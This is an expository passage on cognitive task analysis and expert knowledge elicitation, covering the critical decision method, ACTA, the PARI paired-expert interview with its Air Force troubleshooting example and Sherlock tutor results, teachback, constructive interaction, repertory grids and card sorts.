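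Klein and colleagues called their results a source of hypotheses, not firm evidence for the model. Coding a single incident took them three to seven hours, and they did not formally test whether two coders would agree. Later studies did, and a review of the method by Hoffman, Crandall and Shadbolt (1998) reported good agreement between coders. The review also found that firefighters who retold an incident months later gave much the same account of its main events and decisions. These accounts could still be inaccurate, because someone who has told a story many times may repeat the same errors.

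### Signs of infection in newborn babies

Premature babies can die of an infection within hours, and experienced nurses sometimes suspect one before a blood test confirms it. When asked how they could tell, they tended to say that the baby just looked bad. Crandall and Getchell-Reiter (1993) used the critical decision method with 22 neonatal intensive care nurses with an average of 13 years in nursing. Each described a case in which her assessment had made a difference, first in her own words and then in answer to probing questions.

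The nurses described many more signs in response to the probes than in their free accounts. Together they named 70, and 25 of these did not appear in the medical or training literature of the time. Doctors and nurses already knew to look for changes in skin colour, pauses in breathing, a slow heartbeat and lethargy. The nurses also mentioned muscle tone, swelling and a sick look about the eyes. Often no single sign was alarming, and a nurse responded to several small changes together, or to a change from what was normal for that baby.

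This is the clearest demonstration that incident interviews can recover useful knowledge nobody had written down. The interviews could not show how accurate each sign was, because the nurses chose babies who had turned out to be ill. We don't know how many healthy babies had the same puffy skin or dull eyes. Measuring accuracy would require a study that records the signs in every baby on the ward before anyone knows the test results.

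### Applied cognitive task analysis

Interviewing this way takes skill, and the analysis takes far longer than the interview. Militello and Hutton (1998) therefore designed a shorter procedure for people such as course designers, who have little time and little training in psychology. The procedure, called applied cognitive task analysis (ACTA), consists of three interviews.

For the *task diagram*, the expert divides the job into three to six steps and says which ones need difficult judgments. This takes a few minutes, and the analyst uses it to decide where to spend the rest of the time.

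In the *knowledge audit*, the analyst asks the expert for examples of skills that experts are known for, such as noticing what others miss, improvising, or distrusting faulty equipment. Hoffman's version includes the question "Can you recall an instance where you spotted a deviation from the norm?" For each example, the analyst asks which cues the expert used and why a beginner would find the judgment hard. Because the expert recalls many short episodes instead of one long one, the interview covers more of the job but gives less detail about how one decision led to the next.

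In a *simulation interview*, the expert works through a prepared scenario on paper, on video or in a simulator. At each major event, the analyst asks what is going on, what the expert would do, which cues matter, and what mistakes a novice might make. Since the scenario is in front of the expert, the answers depend less on memory. Several experts can respond to the same case, whereas in the critical decision method each usually brings a different one. But a scenario on paper cannot reproduce the feel of a spongy roof, and what experts say they would do may differ from what they would do in a real fire.

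The analyst combines the answers in a table that lists each difficult judgment, why it is hard, the common errors, and the cues and strategies that experts use. It resembles the table for the chemical plant but covers a whole job.

Militello and Hutton tested ACTA with about two dozen graduate students, who interviewed either firefighters or electronic warfare operators and then wrote training material. All the students had a short introduction to cognitive task analysis. Half also learned ACTA, while the others made up their own questions. The students found ACTA easy to use, and experts in the two fields judged most of the resulting material accurate and important. However, there were few clear differences between the two groups' work. The study shows that beginners can get useful material from experts after a day or so of training, but gives little reason to think that ACTA's particular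 questions were responsible. It also did not measure how much the experts left out, which would have required comparing their answers with a fuller account of the job.

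## The PARI interview: one expert sets a problem for another

The scenario in an ACTA simulation interview unfolds the same way whatever the expert decides. This is a serious limit when the expert repairs equipment, because each test result affects what they try next. The PARI interview deals with this by adding a second expert. One expert invents a fault and works out how the equipment would respond to various tests. The other tries to find the fault, and an analyst asks about each step. PARI stands for precursor (the reason for an action), action, result and interpretation (what the solver concludes from the result).

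Researchers at the US Air Force's Armstrong Laboratory developed the method between 1985 and 1990, in studies of more than 200 aircraft maintenance technicians. Hall, Gott and Pokorny (1995) describe it in full in *A Procedural Guide to Cognitive Task Analysis* and credit Allan Collins, a learning researcher, with the idea of pairing experts.

The Air Force wanted better training because its equipment was becoming more complex, technicians had only a short enlistment in which to master it, and a reorganisation required them to look after several systems instead of one. They would often meet faults that their training had not covered. The usual Air Force task analysis prepared them poorly for this because it recorded what technicians did and largely left out why. One example, for a power supply, lists checking the fuse and then, if the fuse is sound, the rectifier circuits, but doesn't explain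 why the fuse comes first. A technician can repair a simple device without knowing the reasons for each step. On a complex device the listed steps will sometimes not fit the fault, and a technician who knows the reasons can then work out what to do.

Hall and colleagues also cite GUIDON, a program that tried to teach medical diagnosis from MYCIN's rules. Students found the rules hard to understand and remember because they contained neither the strategy a physician follows nor an account of how the body works.

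### Why the solver must not know the fault

In the older Air Force analysis, the expert who demonstrated a repair already knew where the fault was. An expert who knows that a relay is stuck has no reason to suspect anything else, so the analyst doesn't learn how to rule out other possibilities. Hall and colleagues write that experts who don't know the answer consider a much wider range of hypotheses and draw on more of their knowledge of the equipment. They give no figures, but the claim is plausible, and a trainee facing an unknown fault needs to know how to rule things out.

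Keeping the answer secret also guards against hindsight, which may have coloured the fire captain's account of the collapsed floor. A PARI solver names a suspected fault before hearing the result that will support or rule it out, so the transcript records wrong guesses as well as right ones.

### Nine stages

The interview is the centre of a longer procedure:

1. The researchers choose the experts, who teach them about the equipment, beginning with a general diagram and adding detail.
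2. The experts pick out the tasks that demand the most thought, with the help of Air Force surveys of how often technicians do each task and how long it takes to learn.
3. Each expert lists possible faults and their effects. They merge their lists and group together faults that call for similar knowledge. In one electronics specialty they arrived at 15 groups.
4. Each expert designs faults for some of the groups, writes down the symptoms that a technician would see, and keeps the cause secret.
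5. The designer solves their own problem in a trial interview, to prepare for the different tests that a solver might choose. The analyst also gets to know the problem.
6. The other experts solve it without knowing the cause.
7. The experts judge whether the problems are typical of the job and cover its important skills, and rank them by difficulty.
8. Less experienced technicians solve the same problems.
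9. Senior experts who took no part in the interviews look for errors, and for habits or faults peculiar to one air base.

In the eighth stage, the analyst wants to find out what novices know, even if they can't finish the problem. When a novice is stuck, the expert who set the problem first reviews the steps so far. If that doesn't help, the expert suggests which component to investigate, then how to test it, and finally explains the result. A novice who still can't continue alone has probably shown all they know about the problem, and the interview ends.

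### What the analyst asks

The session starts with a written statement of the symptoms. The analyst asks the solver what they can infer from the symptoms, where the fault might be, and which parts of the system they can already rule out. The solver also sketches the parts of the equipment that were in use when the problem appeared.

The later steps all follow the same pattern. The analyst asks, "What would your first (next) action be in solving this problem?" and whether anything has to come before it, such as consulting a diagram or disconnecting a cable. The analyst then asks why the solver is taking this action, and the answer should name the part they are investigating. The first expert states what the equipment would show. Finally, the analyst asks what the result implies about where the fault is, which parts the solver can rule out, which ones they suspect, and why. The solver draws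 a new sketch at each step, and the series shows how their picture of the equipment changes as the search narrows.

The sketches matter because a technician's picture of how a machine works seems to guide what they do with it. In an experiment by Kieras and Bovair (1984), some people learned to operate a simple control panel by rote, while others first learned how it worked inside. The second group learned the procedures faster, remembered them more accurately, and found shortcuts more often.

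Both experts are told to keep the session realistic. The solver should picture the actual equipment and behave as they would in the workshop. The first expert should give each reading as the equipment would display it and challenge any action the solver would not normally take at work.

The PARI interview still needs an analyst, even with two experts talking to each other. Glaser, Lesgold and Gott, in *Implications of Cognitive Psychology for Measuring Job Performance*, argue that experts cannot analyse their own work unaided, because so much of their skill is automatic. Two colleagues are also likely to accept each other's shorthand, whereas an analyst has to ask what it means.

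### A failed resistor test

The manual's worked example comes from a workshop that tests electronics from military jets. When a technician suspects a fault in one of the aircraft's electronic boxes, they take the box out and connect it through a cable and an adapter to a test station, which may contain more than 300 cubic feet of components. The station sends signals into the box and measures what comes back.

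In this problem, the test station is checking a resistor that identifies the box. The display shows a very high resistance, as if the circuit were broken, and lists several remedies, including replacing the resistor. But the resistor is fine. The fault is in the test station itself, where a "pushed pin" has slid back inside a connector and no longer makes contact. The pin is on the path that the station's meter uses to measure resistance.

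An expert identified as R.K. found the fault in nine steps. This table leaves out two consultations of the technical documents and a measurement that only confirmed what he already expected:

| Action | Reason | Result | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look up the failed test | To understand what it measures | The path runs between two particular pins on the box | This is enough information to check the resistor |
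| Unplug the cable and measure the resistance between those pins | To see whether the resistor is good | A reading that R.K. accepts as good | The fault is in the cable, the adapter or the station |
| Run a diagnostic program on the adapter | To check its internal wiring | All voltage checks pass and all resistance checks fail | The fault is in the station, because no part of the adapter or cable is common to all the resistance checks |
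| Run a diagnostic program on the meter | The meter makes all the resistance checks | Voltage checks pass and resistance checks fail | The fault is in the meter or in one of two circuit cards connected with it |
| Measure through the relays that connect the signal to the meter | To look for a break in the lines | Both lines conduct | The relays are setting as they should |
| Check the wiring from the relays to the meter | To look for a break in the rest of the path | On unplugging a cable, R.K. finds the pin pushed in | Problem solved |

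Before the first step, R.K. had said that a pushed pin was more likely than a bad resistor, so he suspected the cable and adapter more than the box. He would leave the station until later because it was harder to troubleshoot. He had guessed the right kind of fault but expected it in the wrong place. A trainee can also learn from his remarks to consider how often each part fails and how much work it takes to check, which a list of his actions would not show.

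### Five passes back over the solution

After the fault is found, the analyst goes through the steps up to five more times, each time for a different purpose. The manual calls these passes "rehashes".

On the first pass, the expert checks that the record is accurate and explains what they needed to know to take each action. The analyst can also clear up anything vague.

In the second rehash, the expert describes what other results each action could have produced and interprets each one. For instance, if the adapter had passed every check, R.K. would have suspected the cable between the adapter and the box. A trainee might encounter that situation even though R.K. did not.

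For the third, the expert names other actions that would have served the same purpose and rates each on a seven-point scale from "much worse" to "much better" than the original. R.K. could have replaced the resistor instead of measuring it. He rated this much worse, because replacing a resistor takes time and a technician should first confirm that it is bad. He could also have measured the resistance further back, at the station's access panel, which he rated only slightly worse. That would have tested the cable and adapter along with the resistor, but he thought it made sense to suspect the box first.

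The fourth rehash covers what else the expert could have investigated at that point. R.K. said it would have been much better to check the adapter before the resistor. Technicians normally do so, but in this problem someone had started the test sequence partway through, and R.K. had concentrated on the box. Without this correction, a trainer might have taught his original order of work as the recommended one.

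Finally, the expert groups the actions and explains the grouping. R.K. put the first two together as ruling out the box and kept the third separate as ruling out the cable and adapter. He then grouped the actions more broadly, putting all three together as an effort to eliminate everything outside the station before looking inside it.

The rehashes add alternatives to the one path the expert took through the problem. A training course needs these because trainees won't all make the same choices. The alternatives are weaker evidence of what the expert was thinking while solving the problem, because someone asked for other possible actions will usually think of some, even if they considered none at the time. R.K. may have gone straight to the resistor, much as Klein's fire officers usually acted without comparing options. His ratings show what he considers good practice when he has time to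 reflect.

### The same result, read by an expert and a novice

A novice working on this problem also ran the diagnostic program on the adapter and heard the same result, that the voltage checks had passed and the resistance checks had failed. He concluded that the adapter or its cable was bad, reasoning that the program was meant to find faults in them and had found some.

R.K. knew that the program tested separate wires in the adapter, one after another. Several wires were unlikely to have broken at once, so the failures probably had a common cause. The only equipment used in all the checks was the station that ran them.

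An analyst who recorded only the two men's actions would have found no difference between them at this step. Hall and colleagues report that this is typical. The novices they studied knew how to take measurements, swap components and run diagnostic programs about as well as experts did, but they didn't understand when a procedure would help or what its result meant. When asked why they took an action, an expert might say that they wanted to rule out the box, while a novice might say that the computer had told them to replace the resistor. If this is right, teaching novices more procedures would do little for them.

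PARI can show such a contrast because experts and novices work on the same problems, whereas the critical decision method relies on experts to imagine what a novice would do. The comparison is less complete for the rehashes. Novices do only the first two, because they were frustrated when the analyst asked for alternatives they could not supply.

### Finding enough experts

PARI requires experts who are hard to find. Supervisors nominate their best working technicians, and the researchers interview each one. In a workforce of 25 to 30, usually only one or two were good enough. Those chosen averaged eight to ten years' experience and still repaired equipment themselves.

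An analysis generally needs six to eight such experts, because they know different parts of the equipment and prefer different methods. At the rate Hall and colleagues report, finding that many requires a pool of 75 to 240 technicians, so the researchers often had to visit a second or third air base. A small company with a single specialist could not use the method unless it could borrow another specialist from elsewhere.

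The researchers also selected experts who could explain technical matters coherently to people outside the field, and preferred those who had recently trained junior staff. This makes good transcripts more likely, but a technician who could say only that it was obviously the relay would probably not have passed the interview. PARI's results therefore show how much articulate experts can report when the questions are good, but not whether the method would help an expert who tends to fall silent.

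### Two training trials

The first trial tested whether PARI interviews could provide the content for a short course. The interviews had shown that novices preferred to swap components one after another until the fault disappeared, which takes little knowledge of how the equipment works. Intermediate technicians used diagnostic programs more but took fewer measurements than they should have. Experts chose among all three methods to suit the situation.

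The researchers turned this progression into three lessons. A trainee first learned to identify which components were in use during a failed test, then to choose a procedure that would check each of them adequately, and finally to choose the procedure that gave the most information for the time, effort and risk involved. A human tutor worked with seven novices individually, on three to five problems that took about an hour each.

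The novices' average score for efficiency, meaning how economically they gathered information, rose from 37 to 92. Their average score for checking every suspect part rose from 84 to 100. Both gains lasted over a weekend. These are very large gains for a few hours' teaching, but there was no control group, and the test problems were of the same type and difficulty as the practice problems. The scores also measured exactly what the tutor had taught. The trial shows that novices can quickly learn to troubleshoot in the way that PARI had identified as expert. It doesn't show whether they would have learned as much from a good technician who had never seen a PARI transcript.

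The second trial was better controlled. Sherlock is a computer program that sets troubleshooting problems and gives hints. At two air bases, 16 trainees spent an average of 20 hours on its 34 problems, spread over about 12 working days, while 16 others continued with their ordinary on-the-job training. All of them took a spoken troubleshooting test before and after:

| Group | Average months of experience | Score before | Score after |
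|---|---|---|---|
| Tutored by Sherlock (16) | 28 | 56.93 | 79.00 |
| On-the-job training (16) | 37 | 53.40 | 58.88 |
| Experienced technicians (13), for comparison | 114 | 82.15 | not applicable |

The tutored trainees scored 20 points higher than the control group, a gap of about one standard deviation, and did nearly as well as technicians with four times their experience. The spoken test used the PARI format, which might have favoured people who had practised on a tutor with a similar design. But the gap was similar on a written test, so the format is unlikely to explain much of the result.

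The trial doesn't show how much the elicitation contributed to this result. Sherlock's trainees also had concentrated practice on 34 problems and a hint when they got stuck, and the control group may have met far fewer difficult faults in those 12 days. A tutor with the same problems and hints, but with content from manuals and ordinary interviews, might have done as well, but nobody built one for the trial. Still, the elicited content is unlikely to have been seriously wrong, since trainees who learned bad methods would hardly have caught up with experienced technicians.

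The trial also does not test the value of pairing experts. Hall and colleagues say that Sherlock's content came from a "PARI-like" analysis, and cite earlier work by a group that included Glaser and Lesgold. Glaser and colleagues describe how that group analysed troubleshooting. An electronics expert who had often watched novices at work pointed out that it was feasible to list in advance nearly every step an expert or a novice was likely to take, even when the fault could be anywhere in a large test station. The resulting map of one complex problem had 55 to 60 points, and the researchers prepared questions for about 45 of them, such as "Why would you do this?" Like PARI, this method used realistic problems and asked for reasons, but Glaser and colleagues do not mention a second expert who invents the fault and keeps it secret.

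A smaller study tested the elicited content without a tutor program. Six technicians with three to ten years' experience were moving to a different kind of test station. The researchers compared PARI results from the old and new jobs and predicted that the technicians would have most difficulty with the structure of the new equipment and with its technical documents. When the technicians could ask an expert questions while solving problems, the great majority of their questions were about these two topics. The four who improved most tended to ask how the equipment worked, while the other two asked mainly how to find things in the documents. The prediction was correct but not very risky, since most people starting on unfamiliar equipment would need to ask about its layout and manuals.

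### How the questions and the setting may affect the answers

PARI asks the technician for the reason behind each action, which is the kind of question Ericsson and Simon warned against. Like the Tower of Hanoi players who had to justify their moves, a technician may work more systematically in a PARI interview than in the workshop. The analyst would then record this more systematic approach as normal expert practice.

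Hall and colleagues discuss the doubts that Nisbett and Wilson raised about such reports. They reply mainly that PARI solvers speak while they work, so they don't have to reconstruct their thoughts from memory. This helps with forgetting, but the question itself can still influence the work, and the rehashes take place after the solution is complete. The manual reports no check of how much the question influences the work, but researchers could measure this by having experts solve similar problems with and without the question and comparing the tests they chose.

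How much this matters depends on the purpose of the interview. A course designer wants to teach good troubleshooting, so the course may benefit if experts troubleshoot slightly better when they have to justify themselves. The effect is a bigger problem for a psychologist who wants to know how experts think at work.

The solver also never touches the equipment. R.K. found the pushed pin when he imagined unplugging a cable and the first expert told him what he would see, but in the workshop he would have had to notice it himself. According to the notes for this problem, it can be made easier by letting the solver see the pin or discover it by jiggling the connections, so the first expert controls how much the solver can perceive. If the first expert doesn't think to mention a faint smell of burning or a connector that feels loose, the solver can't use it and the analyst never hears about it.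 PARI is therefore better suited to reasoning about a system than to judgments made by eye or touch.

Talking also makes every action equally easy. Saying "I'd swap the card" takes a second, but doing it takes perhaps an hour and risks damaging the equipment. Experts choose tests partly by how much time and risk they involve, so the interview could distort the decisions that PARI tries to record. The first expert's challenges and the ratings in the third rehash bring time and risk back into the discussion, but it would also help for an analyst to watch some real repairs.

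### Beyond aircraft maintenance

Hall and colleagues expected the method to work in other technical jobs, but in 1995 they still listed this as something to investigate. It should suit any work that involves finding a hidden cause one test at a time. For example, a physician could hold a patient's file and give a colleague each test result on request. The method would be harder to apply to firefighting, where the situation keeps changing while the officer decides, and the first expert would have to describe sights, sounds and heat all at once.

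There is little evidence of such uses. NDMA's *CTA in E/Affect* (2023), a report from an association of researchers who study decision making at work, collects 14 case studies from fields such as health care, finance and social services. It lists PARI among the methods practitioners use, but its summaries of successful projects mostly describe the critical decision method and applied cognitive task analysis, and do not show what PARI contributed to any of them.

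PARI also seems not to have been compared directly with an interview of a single expert. Its nine stages already provide most of the material for such a comparison. In the fifth stage an expert solves a problem knowing the cause, and in the sixth other experts solve the same problem without knowing it. Counting the hypotheses in the two sets of transcripts would test the claim that experts consider more hypotheses when the cause is kept from them. Because experts design problems in the areas they know best, a fair test would also need some solvers who know the cause but did not design the problem.

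## Explaining to a learner or working with a peer

In a PARI interview, the second expert knows the answer and keeps it secret. Other methods use a second person who doesn't know the answer and either tries to learn it from the expert or works on the problem with the expert. The analyst can take this role, or can bring in a trainee or a colleague and listen to the two of them talk.

Experts working alone have to think of the questions as well as the answers. Some management writers, notably Nonaka and Takeuchi, have expected employees to put their own tacit knowledge into words using metaphors, analogies and open discussion. Gavrilova and Andreeva think this is too much to expect of every employee and would give the job to an analyst, who knows how to ask the questions and whose employer allows time for it.

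Experts who write alone may also stay too general. *Concept Development for Future Domains* (Shadrick, Lussier and Hinkle, 2005) describes how the US Army often developed ideas about future warfare by having one strong thinker think and then write. The results were often very general, and the writers had not discovered the difficulties that appear when someone tries to carry out an idea. These writers were imagining the future rather than describing a skill they already had, but an expert who writes down a familiar procedure alone also has nobody to interrupt them.

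A listener can ask about things the expert finds too obvious to mention. A listener who looks lost shows that a step is missing, even if they can't say which. If the listener disagrees, the expert has to give a reason or withdraw the claim. Shadbolt mentions a type of interview in which the knowledge engineer plays devil's advocate for this purpose.

Winter (1998), in *Dialogue Dynamics, Violin Strings, and the Pragmatics–Semantics Continuum*, studied experts and novices talking about how to change a violin string, focusing on moments when someone signalled that they had not understood. These breakdowns helped to distinguish between instructions, talk that coordinated the two people, and talk about what things were called. An analyst can use breakdowns similarly. A novice who can't find the peg needs to know which part the word refers to, while one who finds it but turns it the wrong way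 needs a better instruction.

### Teachback

Listeners often hide their confusion. *Checking understanding*, a guide for health workers from the Tasmanian Department of Health and Human Services, warns that people often answer yes to "Do you understand?" when they don't, and that many don't want to take up the worker's time. It recommends asking people to explain the main points in their own words, a technique called teachback.

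Teachback comes from conversation theory, which the British cyberneticist Gordon Pask developed in the 1970s. In this theory, people learn through conversations that make knowledge explicit. The reference entry *Conversation Theory (Gordon Pask)* describes teachback as the theory's critical method of learning. Pask separated talk about how to do something from talk about why, which explains one topic in terms of others. He also recognised that two people can believe they agree when they don't, so he wanted the learner to demonstrate understanding by reconstructing the explanation or building a working model of what the teacher had described.

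Johnson and Johnson (1987) adapted teachback for knowledge engineering. The expert describes how they do something, and the interviewer explains it back in the expert's terms. The expert corrects this version, and the interviewer tries again until the expert accepts it. They then repeat the process for the reasons behind the procedure. Teachback checks the interviewer's understanding, as it checks a patient's in a clinic, and also gives the expert a chance to notice what their explanation left out.

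Suppose a baker tells a trainee how to judge when a loaf is ready for the oven: "Poke it. If the dent fills in slowly, it's ready." The trainee restates this as a rule that the loaf needs longer if the dent fills in quickly, and can go in otherwise. The baker accepts the first half but corrects the second, because a dent that never fills in means the dough has risen too long.

The trainee restates the rule with all three outcomes and then applies it: "So tomorrow morning I take the loaves out of the fridge, poke them, and bake the ones that fill in slowly." The baker objects that the poke test won't work for those loaves. Cold dough is stiff, so a dent fills in slowly even when the dough isn't ready. The baker judges cold dough by how much it has grown.

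When they turn to the reasons, the baker says that gas stretches the dough as it rises, until it loses its spring. The trainee puts the two remarks together. A slow dent can mean either that the dough has risen enough or that it is cold, so the test works only on dough at room temperature. The baker agrees, and they have a better rule:

If the dough is at room temperature and a dent made with a finger slowly fills in, the loaf should go in the oven.

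The baker had left out the temperature, probably because they were thinking of dough on a warm bench. The trainee prompted one correction by getting the rule slightly wrong and the other by applying it to a case the baker did not have in mind. If the trainee had repeated the baker's words, the baker would have said yes without mentioning the condition. An interviewer might also have found it by asking "Is it always the case?", but then the baker would have had to think of the exception themselves.

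Teachback ends when both people accept the account, but the account may still be false. The listener can repeat a spurious justification perfectly, and the expert will approve it. Pask's working model is a stronger test. If the trainee follows the rule for a week and the bread is good, the procedure is probably sound, although the explanation about gas could still be wrong.

### Two people who only half understand

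Naomi Miyake studied conversations in which neither person is the teacher, which she called constructive interaction. Two people discuss something that neither fully understands, hoping to understand it better together, and the researcher records them. In *Constructive Interaction and the Iterative Process of Understanding* (1986), she analysed three pairs trying to work out how a sewing machine makes its stitches.

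A sewing machine uses one thread above the cloth and another below. The needle pushes the upper thread down through the cloth, where it forms a loop that the lower thread has to pass through. The lower thread has no free end to put through the loop, so the machine carries the loop right round the bobbin, the small spool that holds the lower thread. Anything that held the bobbin firmly in place would block the loop, so the bobbin sits loosely in its holder, which leaves room for the thread to slip past.

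Miyake described this kind of progress as movement between levels. At one level, people know what something does, such as locking two threads together. To understand how it does this, they need a mechanism, which lies one level down. But each part of the mechanism also does something that needs explaining. People felt they understood once they had found a mechanism, and lost that feeling when they began to question how it worked. The two partners could be at different levels at the same time, so one was satisfied with an explanation the other was still questioning.

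At any point, the partner with more to say took the lead and the other watched. The watching partner made most of the criticisms and was also more likely to suggest a change of topic. The leader was busy building an explanation and so was in a poor position to look for flaws in it. This suggests that a listener can find a gap in an expert's explanation without knowing more than the expert.

Miyake studied three pairs, which is enough to show that this can happen but not how often. The study was also about how people come to understand something new, whereas an analyst usually wants to learn what an expert already knows. Two technicians dealing with a routine fault would have nothing to work out and might hardly speak. The method should work better when the fault puzzles them both.

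### Testing software with two users

In *Constructive interaction*, O'Malley, Draper and Riley (1985) applied Miyake's method to studying how people use computers and described two pilot studies. Designers later adopted the idea for testing software. Two users work through a task together at one computer while a tester records the screen and their conversation. If one reaches for the wrong menu and the other asks why, the answer shows the tester what the first user thought the menu did.

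Working with a peer feels more natural than thinking aloud, since people are used to talking to a partner and not to themselves. However, users who explain their choices to each other are doing what Ericsson and Simon called Level 3 verbalisation, which can change their thinking. A pair may also solve a problem that neither person could have solved alone, and the tester may then conclude that the software is easier to use than it is.

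Studies comparing pairs with individuals have found modest advantages for pairs. Hackman and Biers (1992) found that people testing software in pairs spent more time talking than people working alone, and more time making remarks that were valuable to designers. But van den Haak, de Jong and Schellens (2004), who tested an online library catalogue, found that pairs and individuals thinking aloud revealed similar numbers and types of problems, and they leaned towards individuals for practical reasons. A paired session takes up two people's time, so it has to reveal noticeably more than an individual session to be worthwhile.

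The evidence on expert knowledge is limited because these studies involved software users, not specialists, and measured what the sessions revealed about the software's faults. A direct test would be to give the same cases to similar experts working alone, with a colleague or with a novice, and count the cues and conditions that each arrangement brought out.

### Choosing the partner

A colleague can follow a difficult case at full speed and object with authority, but colleagues also leave a great deal unsaid. Clark and Brennan (1991), in *Grounding in communication*, use the example of two people playing a Mozart piano duet, who cannot coordinate without assuming "a vast amount of shared information". When one technician tells another to check the usual connectors, neither has any reason to list them. If both learned the trade in the same workshop, they may also share a mistaken belief that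 neither will question. A colleague from another workshop would probably ask more questions, because workshops differ in some of what they treat as usual.

A novice doesn't share the expert's assumptions and will have to ask which connectors are the usual ones. The drawback is that experts tend to give novices the textbook account, and a novice can't tell when an answer is too simple.

Experts are poor at judging what a novice needs to hear. Pamela Hinds (1999) asked people with different amounts of experience to predict how long beginners would take to learn tasks on a mobile phone, then a fairly new device. The tasks included saving and erasing a voicemail message, according to OpenSesame, a supplier of online courses. The more expertise people had, the more they underestimated the time.

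Hinds tried having the experts recall when they were learning the skill, and having them read a list of problems that beginners commonly have. Neither made their predictions more accurate. But the experts divided the task into as many steps as the beginners did, so their mistake was about how hard the steps were. An analyst who asks an expert for the steps of a job may therefore get a list that looks complete, but shouldn't rely on the expert to know which steps need more explanation.

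In *Adaptation and Fallibility in Experts' Judgments of Novice Performers*, Larson and Billeter (2017) found that expertise can make competition judges less accurate. In *Bothered by abstraction*, Hinds, Patterson and Pfeffer (2001) had experts and beginners give novices instructions for wiring an electronic circuit. The experts made more abstract and advanced statements and fewer concrete ones. In a second experiment, novices taught by beginners did better on the same task, but those taught by experts did better on a different task in the same field.

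The second result is a reason not to treat abstract answers as a failure, since the experts' general statements evidently contained something the novices could use elsewhere. A program or a written procedure also needs concrete details, which a listener can ask for by saying, "Show me on this circuit."

Experts may make these errors because they lack good cues to what others know, rather than because they assume others know what they know. Tullis and Feder (2023), in *The “curse of knowledge” when predicting others’ knowledge*, drew this conclusion after finding that reducing people's reliance on their own knowledge did not improve their estimates of what others knew. If they are right, telling an expert to imagine being a beginner will do little, but having a beginner explain the procedure back will give the expert the missing cues when the beginner makes mistakes.

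The best single choice may be someone between a novice and a peer. Hinds suggested that people with intermediate expertise may predict beginners' performance more accurately than experts do. A second-year trainee might likewise know enough to recognise an oversimplified answer and still remember what was confusing. With enough time, an analyst could instead hold one session with a novice and another with a peer, and look for conditions that came up in only one.

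### How conversation can distort the account

In a conversation between unequal partners, the senior person may do nearly all the talking. A trainee who depends on the expert for a good report is unlikely to say that the explanation makes no sense. The Tasmanian guide recommends emphasising from the start that the person explaining is responsible for being clear. An analyst can tell both people that each moment of confusion reveals something missing from the explanation, and can ask the trainee to restate every rule, so that restating one doesn't look like a challenge.

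Peers pose a different problem from learners, because two physicians who would treat a patient differently may settle on "it depends" to avoid offending each other. That answer gives the analyst no useful information. The analyst can prevent this by having each physician write down a decision and the main reason for it before they talk. If the decisions differ, the analyst can ask each physician what would have to change about the patient for them to choose the other's treatment. Even if the physicians never agree, their answers may show which cues matter to each.

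In teachback, the listener supplies some of the words, so the expert may accept an explanation that isn't their own. Suppose the trainee in the bakery had read about gas and dough and offered that explanation first. The baker might have agreed because it sounded right, and the analyst would have recorded a textbook's explanation as the baker's. Loftus and Palmer changed what people remembered of a car crash with a single verb, and a paragraph of restatement gives an expert many more suggestions to absorb. A language model that conducts interviews increases this risk because it can produce a fluent restatement after every answer.

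The analyst can reduce the risk that the expert simply agrees with a listener's suggestion by asking for the expert's reason before offering one, and by restating the rule as a plan for a particular case. A plan such as "So I'd bake the cold ones too" is easier to reject than a well-phrased general principle. The transcript should also show who first mentioned each condition. If the listener suggested a condition and the expert only said yes, the analyst should treat it as a guess to check.

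## Sorting and comparison tasks, and how they fared against interviews

In a conversation, experts have to explain their work. An analyst can instead give them a small task, such as comparing three cases or sorting cards into piles, and infer from the results which distinctions they draw. Hoffman and colleagues note that contrived tasks like these can reveal an expert's reasoning without the analyst necessarily asking about it. Experts are often suspicious of these tasks. Shadbolt reports that they may feel they are performing badly, and that their opinion of a technique doesn't indicate how much knowledge it yields.

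### A grid of four woods

The psychologist George Kelly devised the repertory grid, which he published in 1955, to find out how his clients saw the people in their lives. Knowledge engineers later replaced the people with rocks, faults or diseases. The analyst picks three cases and asks the expert how two of them are alike but different from the third. The answer gives a contrast with two ends, and the expert rates every case on it. They repeat this with another three cases until the expert runs out of new contrasts.

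Suppose a furniture restorer considers oak, sweet chestnut and pine, and says that the first two have open pores while pine is smooth. Two more comparisons produce contrasts about rot and colour. The restorer's ratings, from 1 to 5, make this invented grid:

| Wood | Lasts outdoors (1) to rots (5) | Open pores (1) to smooth (5) | Brown (1) to pale (5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oak | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Sweet chestnut | 1 | 1 | 2 |
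| Beech | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Pine | 4 | 5 | 5 |

A simple way to measure the distance between two cases is to add up the differences between their ratings, ignoring minus signs. For oak and beech, this is |1 − 5| + |1 − 4| + |2 − 4| = 4 + 3 + 2 = 9, out of a possible 12. Beech and pine are 3 apart. Oak and chestnut have identical ratings, so the distance between them is 0.

The restorer presumably knows that oak and chestnut are different woods, so the grid must lack a contrast that separates them. The analyst asks, "If I handed you a board, how would you know which of the two it was?" The restorer would look for pale flecks running across the grain, which oak has and chestnut lacks. The new contrast runs from obvious flecks (1) to none (5). Oak gets 1 and chestnut 5, so they are now 4 apart. If the analyst asks whether this always works, the restorer may add that the flecks show clearly only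 on boards cut towards the centre of the log.

An interviewer could have asked the same question, but only after learning that people confuse oak with chestnut. With the grid, an outsider can find the question by noticing the zero.

Two contrasts can also have similar ratings. The ratings for pores and colour differ by only 2 points in total across the four woods, so the analyst might ask whether brown woods always have open pores. The restorer says no, because cherry is brown and smooth. The ratings matched because of which woods were chosen, and adding cherry to the grid corrects this.

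The distances look more exact than they are. They give every contrast equal weight, although knowing that a wood rots outdoors is little help in identifying the wood of a chair leg. The expert also has to name each contrast, so the grid cannot capture a distinction the expert has no words for.

It is also unclear whether comparing cases in threes helps. Nicholson (1992) wrote a program, described in *Knowledge Acquisition for Knowledge-Based Systems*, that drew out volunteers' knowledge of a subject in two ways. One was the repertory grid, which relies on such comparisons. In the other, volunteers gave examples of each class and could consider the classes in any grouping they liked. The two methods produced equally accurate knowledge, but the grid took the volunteers more effort.

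### Card sorts, ladders and rationed facts

In a card sort, the expert puts cards with the names of cases on them into piles, labels the piles, then shuffles the cards and sorts them again on a different basis. Shadbolt describes a geologist who sorted 18 igneous rocks seven times, by grain size, colour, density and so on. The analyst recorded which pile each rock went into, producing a table much like a repertory grid.

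The rocks dunite, lherzolite and peridotite shared a pile in all seven sorts. As with oak and chestnut, it is worth asking why. Here the answer is that peridotite is a family of rocks that includes the other two, so the cards mixed a class with its own members.

Sorting is quick, and the results are easy to analyse. The cards can show pictures, such as X-rays, so an expert can group them by eye before trying to say what each group has in common. Shadbolt recommends recording the session, because experts make useful asides while they sort.

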